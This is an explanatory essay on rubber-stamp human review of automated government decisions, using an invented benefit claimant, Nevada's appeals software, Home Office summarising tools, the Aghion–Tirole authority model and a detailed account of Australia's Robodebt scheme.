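# Rubber-stamp human review of algorithmic decisions in government

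## How a machine's output becomes an official decision

Governments make very large numbers of decisions about individual people, such as who gets a benefit and how much, who has to pay money back, and whom to investigate. For many of these decisions, an agency's computer system produces a result and an official approves it. This official is the reviewer, whose approval should come before the result affects the person. Some reviewers examine the case and would have changed the result if the evidence had supported a different one. Others would have approved any result within the system's normal range, and their approval is a rubber stamp. The file looks the same in both cases, with a name, a date and an approved result.

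### One claim

Helen Marsh, an invented claimant, applies for an income-based benefit after her employer cuts her hours. On the online form she declares earnings of $900 a month. The benefits office's software fetches her employer's payroll records through a data link to the tax authority. They show $900 in most months and $2,100 in May, when the employer paid her overdue wages. The software uses the form and the records to produce an output, which appears on a caseworker's screen. The records themselves are a few clicks away. The caseworker either approves the output or overrides it by replacing it with a different result. Overnight, the office sends Marsh a letter stating the amount she will get or refusing her claim. If she thinks the decision is wrong, she can appeal, and another official looks at the claim.

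Nevada handles real unemployment appeals in much this way. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the parties attend a hearing over Zoom. Software that the state developed with Google then compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and drafts a recommended decision. A referee, the state employee who rules on the appeal, verifies the findings and the cited law before issuing the final decision. Nevada uses the software at the appeal, the stage Marsh would rely on to correct an earlier mistake.

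### What appears on the screen

The output that Marsh's caseworker reviews could be a calculation, a flag for investigation, a recommendation or a decision, and approving it means something different in each case.

A calculation applies a formula to Marsh's earnings to produce a weekly rate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, gives the standard example of a system that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. If the inputs are right, there is little to judge, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes plain calculations from the special duties that apply to automated decisions. But someone had to decide before the calculation whether to treat May as typical of Marsh's year. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false debts because its calculation treated uneven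 earnings as even.

When the output is a flag, the system marks the mismatch between $900 and $2,100 and puts the claim in a queue for investigators. Nobody has yet ruled on her entitlement, but she may wait weeks for money and have to find old payslips. The choice to investigate also has legal weight. The Canadian guide lists it among administrative decisions, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who instruct Australia's legislative drafters, lists it among decisions that call for judgement.

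A recommendation might read "refuse: income above limit", next to a button marked "approve". The caseworker starts with an answer and needs a reason to reject it. When the output is a decision, the system refuses the claim and sends the letter with no official involved. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that an Australian agency needs express authority in legislation to automate decisions in this way.

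A process in which software recommends and a caseworker decides can become automated in effect, without any change to the software or the job description. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that this happens when the caseworker accepts a recommendation mainly because the system produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation".

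Systems also differ in how they produce an output, which affects what a reviewer can check. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote, such as refusing a claim if earnings in any month exceed the limit. A caseworker with access to the rules and some time can trace a refusal to the month that triggered it. Because the system applies the same rules to every claim, its errors are uniform, and every claimant with one unusually high month gets the same wrong result.

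Developers build a learned system by fitting software to data, such as thousands of old claims with known outcomes. For Marsh, it might produce a score of 0.83 for the risk of misdeclared income. Nobody wrote out the rule behind that number, so the caseworker can check it only against the evidence. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) says that administrators can trace an odd result from a traditional database query step by step, while the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even to reproduce.

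A language model, a learned system that produces text, could summarise Marsh's file or draft her refusal letter. The UK Home Office has piloted one that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. Omissions are hard to spot in these summaries. If the summary of Marsh's file left out her explanation of the overdue wages, it would still read well, and the caseworker would notice the gap only by going back to the file.

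### When somebody checks

A person can check the machine's output before it takes effect, check it only after the claimant appeals, or supervise the overall process without approving individual decisions.

Most people picture human review as a check before a decision takes effect. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage the most consequential, because the operator can still step in before anyone suffers harm. It also requires the most attention from officials, who must look at every claim, including the great majority that nobody would dispute.

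Appeals cost the office far less because most people don't bring one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office refuses 1,000 claims a month, 50 of them wrongly, and that one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals. Only five of the wrong refusals then reach a human being. Even if the appeal officer is careful, independent and free to change anything, and corrects all five, the other 45 stand. Marsh, meanwhile, has had no benefit since the letter arrived, and she has to work out for herself that May was the problem.

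A supervisor of the stream of decisions watches refusal rates, samples and alarms, and can halt the system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a 2026 paper that sorts these arrangements by cause and effect, defines this role as one in which the system produces decisions by default and a human can prevent, modify or override them. The supervisor is well placed to notice that refusals doubled after a software update, but will probably miss a single wrong refusal in an ordinary week.

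*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) treats a supervisor who watches and does nothing as contributing something, because the supervisor would have intervened if the output had been defective. The argument works only if the supervisor would in fact have done so. Similarly, whether the caseworker's approval of Marsh's refusal was real depends on what the caseworker would have done with a bad output, which a single approved file cannot show.

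An office can combine these checks, and it makes little sense to use the heaviest one everywhere. EDPS (2026) advises more formal and robust oversight where processing puts people's rights at high risk, and allows lighter forms elsewhere. For example, an office might reasonably let rate calculations run under supervision but require an official to approve each refusal.

### "Human in the loop"

Officials and suppliers describe much of this as having a "human in the loop". The phrase has at least three origins, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises a grave action. In machine learning, the human's interactions with the system become material for further training. A caseworker who approves each refusal resembles the human in the weapons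 debate. If the caseworker's clicks only helped to train next year's model, the machine-learning sense would still apply, but Marsh would have no protection.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the image of the loop to control engineering, where it is an actual circuit. Sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the moving parts, and the effects come back through the sensors. A person in that circuit controls something. In everyday speech, by contrast, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. So an official who merely receives a copy of Marsh's refusal is in the loop in the everyday sense. Wilson, Swana and colleagues call exploiting this vagueness "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

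*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. These terms have no obvious place for appeals, but they would still help a good deal if officials kept to them, which they don't. When a member of parliament asked how the Home Office was monitoring its asylum tools, the minister replied in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that the department had designed the summarising tool with the "Human in the Loop" principle in mind, meaning that decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim. This rules out a machine decision but leaves open whether the official reads the transcript or only the summary, which an applicant would want to know.

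### Why the official stays and why the system arrives

Governments have legal reasons to keep a person involved in automated decisions. According to Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, a law that authorises such decisions must name a person, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility, and it typically treats the system's decision as that person's own. That person is usually a minister or the head of an agency, who will never see Marsh's file, so an agency can meet this requirement without having anyone review the decision. The stronger legal reason for having a caseworker is that some decisions require judgement. If the statutory test is whether Marsh has made reasonable efforts to find more work, a system that applies fixed criteria to everyone may not consider her case on its merits, which the law requires.

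Trust is another reason. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies not to automate where doing so would significantly undermine public confidence in government. In their account of the state's appeals software, published by the association of US state chief information officers (NASCIO, 2025), Nevada officials stress a "human-centered" philosophy and connect fairness and efficiency in appeals with public trust.

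Agencies may also use human review to deflect blame, though the evidence for this is mostly critics' inference, not anything an agency has admitted. Wilson and colleagues quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies give agencies a loophole for adopting flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The EDPS likewise warns against adding a human to deflect accountability. In Marsh's case, the office can blame the caseworker whose name is on the refusal, regardless of how much power the caseworker had to change it.

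For all of these reasons, an official needs to spend time on the case, but agencies often buy the system to save that time. Nevada turned to its software because it had a backlog of appeals and too few referees. Officials there told The Nevada Independent that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it. An agency spokesperson said human review would take another 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. On an appeal that used to take three hours, the state can review the ruling properly and still save more than two hours. An appeal that used to take ten minutes would take longer than before, and the state could save time only by cutting the review. Skip Daly, a state senator who doubted the savings, also worried about habit, saying, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

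In small pilots in 2024, Home Office officials who used a summarising tool got through interview transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. Norris put the saving at 32 per cent in an answer of March 2026, which implies roughly 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Reading the evidence is part of deciding, and officials would otherwise have spent those 23 minutes on the applicant's own words. This makes it hard to accept the Home Office's position that its tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". The Canadian guide treats a summary that an officer uses to determine eligibility as partial automation of the decision, which seems the better description.

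A tool can save time without reducing scrutiny, because officials also spend hours typing and looking for the right section of a statute. Nevada argues that its tool relieves referees of this work so they can put their effort into analysis. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, expects the opposite in many offices, because systems introduced to save time can also make officials more likely to defer and less able to detect failure. Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the system failed to report.

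### How common this is

Official counts cover tools, so they give only a rough idea. In April 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published an inventory of 3,611 AI uses in federal agencies for 2025, and agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the listed uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Many of the uses do not involve decisions about individuals, and the inventory covers AI, so it is a poor guide to older rule-based software.

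The high-impact label applies where an AI output is the "principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that had the equivalent label in 2024 but lost it in 2025, more than half of them because the agency said the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency can make that claim more easily, and so avoid the label, when an official approves each result.

According to the minister Ian Murray, United Kingdom departments publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). The repository of these records held 125 when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared in 2026.

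A count of tools doesn't show how many claims each one processes or how often officials change the result. Marsh's caseworker has formal authority, the recognised right to decide her claim. To have real authority, meaning effective control over what happens to the claim, the caseworker also needs the power to change the result, information about the grounds for it, time to examine it and the willingness to disagree. An official who has only formal authority is a figurehead. Officials approve benefit refusals, debts, care assessments and military targets that a system has worked out. When is their approval a real decision rather than only a signature?

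## What makes an approver a figurehead

People who study organisations have long distinguished formal from real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the example of a large company where shareholders have limited control over the board, the board may follow the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp projects proposed by the company's divisions. Everyone above the divisions has the right to refuse, but the divisions still get much of what they propose.

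An official can be a figurehead for one kind of decision and not for another. Helen Marsh's caseworker might be a figurehead when the system refuses claims on income data, but have real authority to decide whether Marsh has made reasonable efforts to find work. A rubber stamp is a single approval, so a caseworker with real authority can rubber-stamp a file by approving it unchecked and still not be a figurehead.

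### The four conditions

An approval is empty if the reviewer lacks any of the four conditions for real authority: power, information, time or willingness to disagree. Suppose the system recommends refusing Marsh's claim because of the $2,100 in May. That money was overdue wages, so the recommendation is wrong, and a caseworker with all four conditions would override it.

A caseworker without the power to change the result can read the payroll records and see the mistake, but the only alternative to "approve" is "recalculate", which runs the same formula on the same records and returns the same refusal. A caseworker who sees only "refuse: income above limit" has no reason to look at May. If the office expects 40 decisions an hour, the caseworker has 90 seconds per claim, which isn't enough to read a year of payroll records even if they are a click away. Finally, a caseworker with the power,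 the records and enough time might notice the odd month and still approve the refusal, because an override needs a written justification and a manager's consent. Marsh gets the same letter in each case. More of one condition doesn't make up for the lack of another, since extra time doesn't help a caseworker who can't open the records.

In practice, an approver can meet the conditions only partly. A caseworker with 90 seconds to review a claim may still catch one filed under the wrong name, and so have real authority over obvious errors but not subtle ones.

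The closest published match to this list is in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). They argue that a person supervising a system needs causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions to reduce the risks it creates. The "recalculate" button is what they call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to make a difference. They don't list time separately. A shortage of time would appear as missing knowledge or as a failure of self-control, which for them includes the ability to stay focused on the task. Time should be listed separately for a benefits office because managers can give caseworkers every record and still set a quota that stops them from reading any.

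Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. Neither caseworker helped Marsh, but on this account the one who couldn't see the records is not to blame for the refusal, even though they signed the file. The one who saw the mistake but wanted to avoid the paperwork is to blame, provided that the office left them a real choice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about how to design oversight jobs, adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating.

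### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, defines quasi-automation as using people only to rubber-stamp decisions in an otherwise fully automated system. He worries that rules for automated decisions will not apply once a person has approved the result, however little that person did.

One of Wagner's cases is the search of air passengers at borders. Software uses booking records and social media data to estimate how likely each passenger is to be a criminal, and police officers choose the probability at which they will search someone. Officers can in theory ignore a lead, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely, partly because the police use the searches to test the software and so need the results of fruitless searches as much as successful ones. The officers can improve the software later, but that doesn't help the passenger they have just searched. Wagner's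 evidence about what officers do is thin. He relies on conversations with people who know the field and on a figure from Frontex, the EU border agency, that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. That figure describes ordinary border checks, not the handling of software leads.

His case of Facebook's content moderators shows another way to lose control. They had a few seconds for each item, and an algorithm chose which complaints they saw. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the general point that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives a decision-maker sees can shape the decision without the right to approve it. Marsh's caseworker might have no say over which claims appear on the screen, even with complete control over every refusal shown there.

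Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

- **Time:** how long the operator has for the task.
- **Qualification:** how well the operator's training fits it.
- **Liability:** how much legal blame falls on the operator if something goes wrong. He treats heavy liability as a warning sign.
- **Support:** whether the operator gets help, including psychological help, with demanding or disturbing work.
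- **Adaption:** whether the operator has to fit in with the system or the system serves the operator.
- **Information:** whether the operator can see everything relevant.
- **Agency:** whether the operator has the authority to change the result and regularly does so.

Most of these criteria describe the four conditions or the working conditions that support them. Liability is different because it doesn't show a lack of control, even though an organisation may well keep a person in the process to take the blame. Surgeons, for example, are heavily liable for work they control. Wagner's agency criterion can also make a good reviewer look like a rubber stamp, because it counts rare disagreement as a warning sign. If 99 of every 100 outputs are right, a perfect reviewer overrides only one.

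### Approvals that look similar

The British monarch's assent to a bill is almost automatic, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. The monarch is a figurehead, but a harmless one, because both houses of Parliament have already debated the bill and voted on it, and nobody relies on the monarch to catch mistakes. But when an office tells Marsh that an official has decided her claim, it encourages her to rely on that official. A court clerk who enters a judge's order is not a figurehead, because the clerk never had the right to decide what the order says.

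Ministers are responsible for far more decisions than they could read. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a factory requisitioned by the wartime government argued that the order was invalid. The law gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, but an assistant secretary in the ministry had made the decision and no commissioner had considered it personally. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. In a judgment that the UK Supreme Court quoted in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), Lord Greene observed that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". The law treats the official's decision as the minister's own.

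In *Carltona*, an assistant secretary made the decision and the minister answered to Parliament for it, so the minister had not failed to review anything. If the assistant secretary had merely approved a computer's list of factories, the order would still have gone out on the minister's authority, but nobody in the ministry would have chosen the factory.

Parliament can also require a minister to decide personally. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain the politician Gerry Adams without trial in Northern Ireland. The legislation allowed a junior minister to sign, but the order could be made only where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that the person was involved in terrorism. The UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to consider the case himself, so the order was invalid. The judges did not think this was impossible, since a later Secretary of State, Merlyn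 Rees, had considered all such orders personally. Several former ministers and judges attacked the ruling as a threat to the ordinary running of government. Under the ruling, signing a decision and considering it are separate acts that different people may perform.

For the same reason, it doesn't matter much whether a machine makes the signature. Marsh's letter probably carries a printed one, but neither a printed nor a handwritten signature shows whether a caseworker reviewed her file.

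Honest agreement causes the most trouble of all the things that look like rubber-stamping. If another claimant's earnings really are above the limit, the system recommends refusal, and the caseworker reads the records, checks the months and approves the refusal. The file looks like a rubber-stamped one, although this caseworker would have overridden the recommendation if the records had not supported it.

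### Why it can be rational to approve without checking

A reviewer can rubber-stamp decisions without being lazy or timid. Aghion and Tirole built a mathematical model in which a sensible person with full power to refuse approves whatever subordinates propose.

The model has a superior, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. They can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look identical at first, but each would bring the superior some gain or loss, and the subordinate some private benefit or cost, such as better career prospects or extra work. At least one project is so bad for each of them that neither would pick one blindly. Doing nothing gives both a payoff of zero.

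The superior and the subordinate then each try to find out what the projects are worth. The superior learns everything with probability E and the subordinate with probability e; otherwise, they learn nothing. Higher probabilities take more effort. A subordinate who knows the facts recommends the project he likes best, and one who doesn't says so and recommends nothing. The superior then chooses.

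Her own favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. It measures how close their interests are, and at α = 1 his favourite is as good for her as her own. There are three possibilities:

| Who knows the facts | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The superior, with or without the subordinate | E | She picks her own favourite |
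| Only the subordinate | (1 − E)e | She approves his favourite |
| Neither | (1 − E)(1 − e) | Nothing |

When only the subordinate knows the facts, the superior can approve his proposal and expect αB, do nothing and get zero, or pick another project blindly and risk a loss. Since αB is more than zero, she approves, although she could refuse. The subordinate has real authority in these cases, which make up a share (1 − E)e of the total.

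If the subordinate always knows the facts (e = 1) and the superior learns them 80 per cent of the time, the subordinate has real authority in the other 20 per cent of cases. If her workload grows until she learns them only 5 per cent of the time, his share rises to 95 per cent, although nobody has changed her title or powers. Setting e at 1 is a simplification, because in the model complete certainty would take unlimited effort. With e = 0.9, his share still rises from 18 to 85.5 per cent.

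How much the superior loses depends on α. Not counting her effort, her expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB. Suppose B is 100 and e is 1. If α is 0.9, the fall in E from 0.8 to 0.05 reduces her gain from 98 to 90.5, a loss she may accept for the time she saves. If α is 0.5, her gain drops from 90 to 52.5.

The same formula shows how much checking is worthwhile for her. A small increase in E gains her (1 − αe)B per unit, and she keeps checking until the extra effort outweighs that gain. With e = 1, the gain per unit is half of B when α is 0.5 but only a tenth of B when α is 0.9. So the better informed the proposer is, and the closer his interests are to hers, the less she checks.

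Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both reduce how much a superior checks. A superior with many subordinates divides her effort among them, so she learns less about each proposal. When the decision is urgent, she makes only a cursory investigation, and if α is high enough she approves without checking at all. The slides for the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) apply a related model to software and use the phrase "real machine authority" for what happens when one person has to exercise judgement over too many situations.

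An uninformed superior can sometimes protect herself, though. In the basic model, she prefers any project the subordinate might propose to doing nothing, but in a footnote Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one possible project would harm her. If the subordinate can prove what a project is worth, she can withhold approval until he has ruled out the harmful one. Marsh's caseworker could similarly withhold approval from any refusal that came without the monthly figures, even without knowing whether the refusal was wrong.

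### When the proposer is a program

In this model, the subordinate's private benefit determines which project he recommends and how hard he works, since he has more reason to learn the facts when his superior is unlikely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation always keeps its superiors somewhat overloaded, because a superior who is too busy to interfere loses control but gets more initiative from her subordinates.

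Theories of this kind largely predate modern AI and do not treat an AI model as a decision-maker, as *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposes applying Aghion and Tirole's model to a robot and a human, treating both as strategic actors. That may suit a machine that pursues its own goals, but the software that works out Marsh's entitlement has no career to advance and does not try harder when the caseworker is busy. The defence of overload therefore fails, because an office that cuts its caseworkers' time saves wages but doesn't get the better proposals that the model predicts.

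The superior's half of the model still applies when a program makes the proposals, because it depends only on what she knows and how good the proposals tend to be. In that case, α can stand for the quality of the program's outputs by the caseworker's own standards, with no reference to interests. If the outputs are usually good, a caseworker who knows nothing about a claim still does best to approve the program's output.

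The benefits office differs from the model in two ways that make matters worse for Marsh. First, the model's subordinate admits when he doesn't know, but benefits software can return a result for every claim, including those it has got wrong. The output then decides every case in which the caseworker hasn't learned the facts, a share of 1 − E. In the invented office described earlier, 50 of the 1,000 refusals each month are wrong. If caseworkers who learn the facts always correct a wrong refusal, they correct 40 of the 50 at E = 0.8, but only two or three at E = 0.05. Second, the superior in the model is herself harmed by a bad choice, and she checks more when she has more at stake, whereas a caseworker who approves a wrong refusal leaves Marsh without the money.

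A more reliable system may give the reviewer less reason to check its decisions. Athey, Bryan and Gans model an organisation that can give authority over a decision to a person or to an AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. The AI's choice may fit the organisation's aims better, but the person needs a reason to learn the facts. When the organisation wants that effort, it becomes more likely to give the person authority and invests less in making the AI reliable. The result suggests that agencies can't assume caseworkers will check as carefully once the software improves.

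The caseworker who approves Marsh's refusal without reading it is a figurehead whether or not the program itself holds power. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that an organisation's rules can give a machine's outputs authority without the system holding authority as a person in a role does. If anyone decided Marsh's claim, it was probably whoever chose to treat one month above the limit as grounds for refusal, and that person never saw her file.

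## Robodebt and the removal of the human check

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. It is a standard example of officials rubber-stamping a computer's decisions, but that description fits only part of the scheme. In the best-known phase, which began in earnest in September 2016, no official approved the debts. In the other phases, staff worked on the files but had little power to stop a false debt.

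### Manual checks before 2015

DHS had compared its records with those of the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) for years. Employers told the ATO how much they had paid each worker, usually as a yearly total, while people on benefits declared their earnings to DHS every fortnight. When the figures didn't match, a compliance officer might investigate. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, described this work in the overview chapter of its July 2023 report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

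Officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer used legal powers to get more detailed pay information from the employer. DHS could raise a debt only after that. These officers had real authority because they could find out what a person had earned and drop the case if nothing was owed.

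Before Robodebt, the computer only flagged discrepancies, but Robodebt turned them into debts. DHS proposed to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure, and the Royal Commission found that reducing staff involvement was critical to those savings. The Commission also doubted that there was that much money to recover, because a discrepancy doesn't always mean an overpayment and officers had probably already recovered most of what people owed by starting with the worst cases.

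### How averaging created false debts

The law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, but the ATO often had only a yearly total. DHS's software used income averaging, which divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she draws benefit and correctly declares no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. Under a simplified rule, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. The system then calculates an overpayment for each benefit fortnight of

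(1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = A$400

or A$5,200 over the 13 fortnights. In fact she owes nothing. DHS also added a 10 per cent penalty to debts, which would bring the demand to A$5,720.

An official who looked at her 13 payslips would have seen that they were all for fortnights when she wasn't on benefit, and closed the case. Even without the payslips, an official could have seen from DHS's own records that she had been off benefit for half the year, which was a good reason to ask when she had worked.

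Checking the ATO's figure would not have helped, because A$26,000 is correct. A second worker might have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, drawn benefit in the same 13 fortnights and declared no earnings. DHS really would have overpaid him by A$5,200. The two cases look identical after averaging, so a reviewer would need evidence about individual fortnights to tell them apart.

Before 2015, officers had used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the figure was about right. Averaging does little harm when earnings are steady, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings. In a Senate committee chapter reproduced by Barnold Law (2022), a youth worker on day, afternoon and night shifts said it was impossible to report earnings accurately. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a judgment approving the settlement of a class action over the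 debts, Murphy (2021) considered that the problem should have been obvious to senior public servants and the responsible minister.

Ministers nevertheless insisted that the system had not changed. They were right in a narrow sense, because the formula for calculating a debt was the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) explains that what had changed was the information DHS put into it. The software now supplied an average instead of the pay details that officers had once looked into.

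### What the online version removed

DHS first tried the online system, the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), on about 1,000 people. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 notices a week, matching the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

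Robodebt removed the officer's enquiries as well as the officer's approval. DHS no longer asked employers for details. Instead, it wrote to recipients and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't, the software averaged their income and DHS raised a debt. People had to produce evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although DHS's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters and instructed compliance officers to direct people back to the website.

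Many people never replied. DHS wrote to the addresses it had on file, which were often years old, and only about 40 per cent of people in its 2015 pilots made contact. DHS could therefore expect to raise debts against most people without hearing from them.

People who replied could still be given a false debt. The letter told recipients to confirm the employer's name and their total earnings for the period. The casual worker would have confirmed the A$26,000, because it was correct, and the software would have used her answer to produce the same false debt. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online process, according to the overview in Tasmanian Times.

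An official might also have caught cruder mistakes. AUSPUBLAW's *Administrative law and Centrelink's "robodebt" system* (2017) describes how the system could count the same wages twice when a recipient and the ATO had recorded an employer under different names. A person comparing the two entries would probably have noticed the duplication. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* recounts the Royal Commission's finding that the software would keep applying its rules until a person changed them.

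### Staff who couldn't stop a debt

The scheme had begun with a manual version in 2015. Compliance officers handled the cases, but if a recipient didn't respond, they were to rely on the ATO figures and raise a debt. This is much closer to rubber-stamping. Colleen Taylor, one of these officers, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She called this a fraudulent act, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). Taylor had the information and was willing to disagree, but she lacked the power to act on what she knew. A year later she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, to warn that the way officers assessed income had changed dramatically, but averaging continued for more than two and a half years afterwards.

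After the online system failed, DHS brought staff back in large numbers, hiring people on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms to cope with enquiries. Services Australia, which replaced DHS, lists two later versions of the scheme: Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government's response to the inquiry, gives 220,439 reviews under the OCI and 928,751 under the two later versions combined. So about four-fifths of the reviews in these three versions took place after DHS had brought staff back.

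Adding staff did not increase scrutiny of the method. The Senate committee's chapter in Barnold Law describes staff who couldn't override the automated processes. In one of several anonymous accounts published by Riotact (2023), a former employee told the Royal Commission that colleagues at their service centre had recognised averaging as illegal and unfair from the first day. There is less evidence on the later versions than on the OCI, and an officer who received a full set of payslips could presumably use them. But where a recipient sent nothing, averaging remained the default until November 2019.

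| Period | What staff did before DHS raised a debt | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Read the file, contacted the recipient, got pay details from the employer | Real |
| Manual version, from 2015 | Handled the case, but relied on ATO figures if the recipient didn't respond | Nominal |
| Online version, from 2016 | Nothing, in most cases | None |
| Later versions | Answered enquiries and helped with reviews, with averaging still the default | Nominal for averaged debts |

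### Why appeals did not fill the gap

Under Robodebt, even a successful appeal usually cancelled one debt and left DHS free to use the same method on everybody else.

A recipient could first ask DHS for an internal review. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran these reviews in 2017, accepted at the Royal Commission that averaging could produce inaccurate figures. But The New Daily's *Senior official admits 'flawed assumptions' underpinned robodebt* (2023) reported a view within the department that it could rely on ATO data. A reviewer who held that view would have upheld the casual worker's debt, because the ATO's figure for her total income was correct.

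People could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set the debt aside. To appeal, they needed the confidence to challenge the government and some idea of how it had calculated the debt, which the notices didn't explain. Some did, and a number of tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove that anyone owed money.

The law required the government to apply its policy with due regard to the tribunal's relevant decisions. DHS disagreed with these decisions and should have referred them for a possible appeal to the tribunal's higher level. Instead, it carried out each decision for the individual concerned and ignored the reasoning. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of finding out that the argument had worked.

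DHS used a similar tactic when a recipient named Masterton took it to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt. DHS then recalculated the debt from other evidence and reduced it to nil, hoping to end the case without defending averaging and risking a ruling on it.

A second case, *Amato*, forced a change. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged ATO data could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The minister then announced that the government would stop raising debts on averaging alone. A few days later, in November, the government formally settled *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt's defective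 algorithm* treated this as a court finding against the scheme, which is fair, although the government was no longer contesting the point.

The defect identified in *Amato* was a lack of evidence. Under Murphy's declarations in the class action, a debt decision was invalid if the Commonwealth relied solely on averaged ATO data, with no other evidence to support the assumed earnings. The debts would therefore have been just as unlawful if DHS had hired an official to approve each of the 20,000 weekly notices without looking at any payslips.

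### Who knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Macdonald quotes an email in which David Mason, an acting director at DSS, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required income to be assessed fortnightly.

A brief to ministers in February 2015 still said the proposal would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. By early March, the draft Cabinet submission no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was required. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the proposal had changed so fundamentally. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March.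 Its members could have refused, but the submission they received left out averaging, which made the scheme unlawful.

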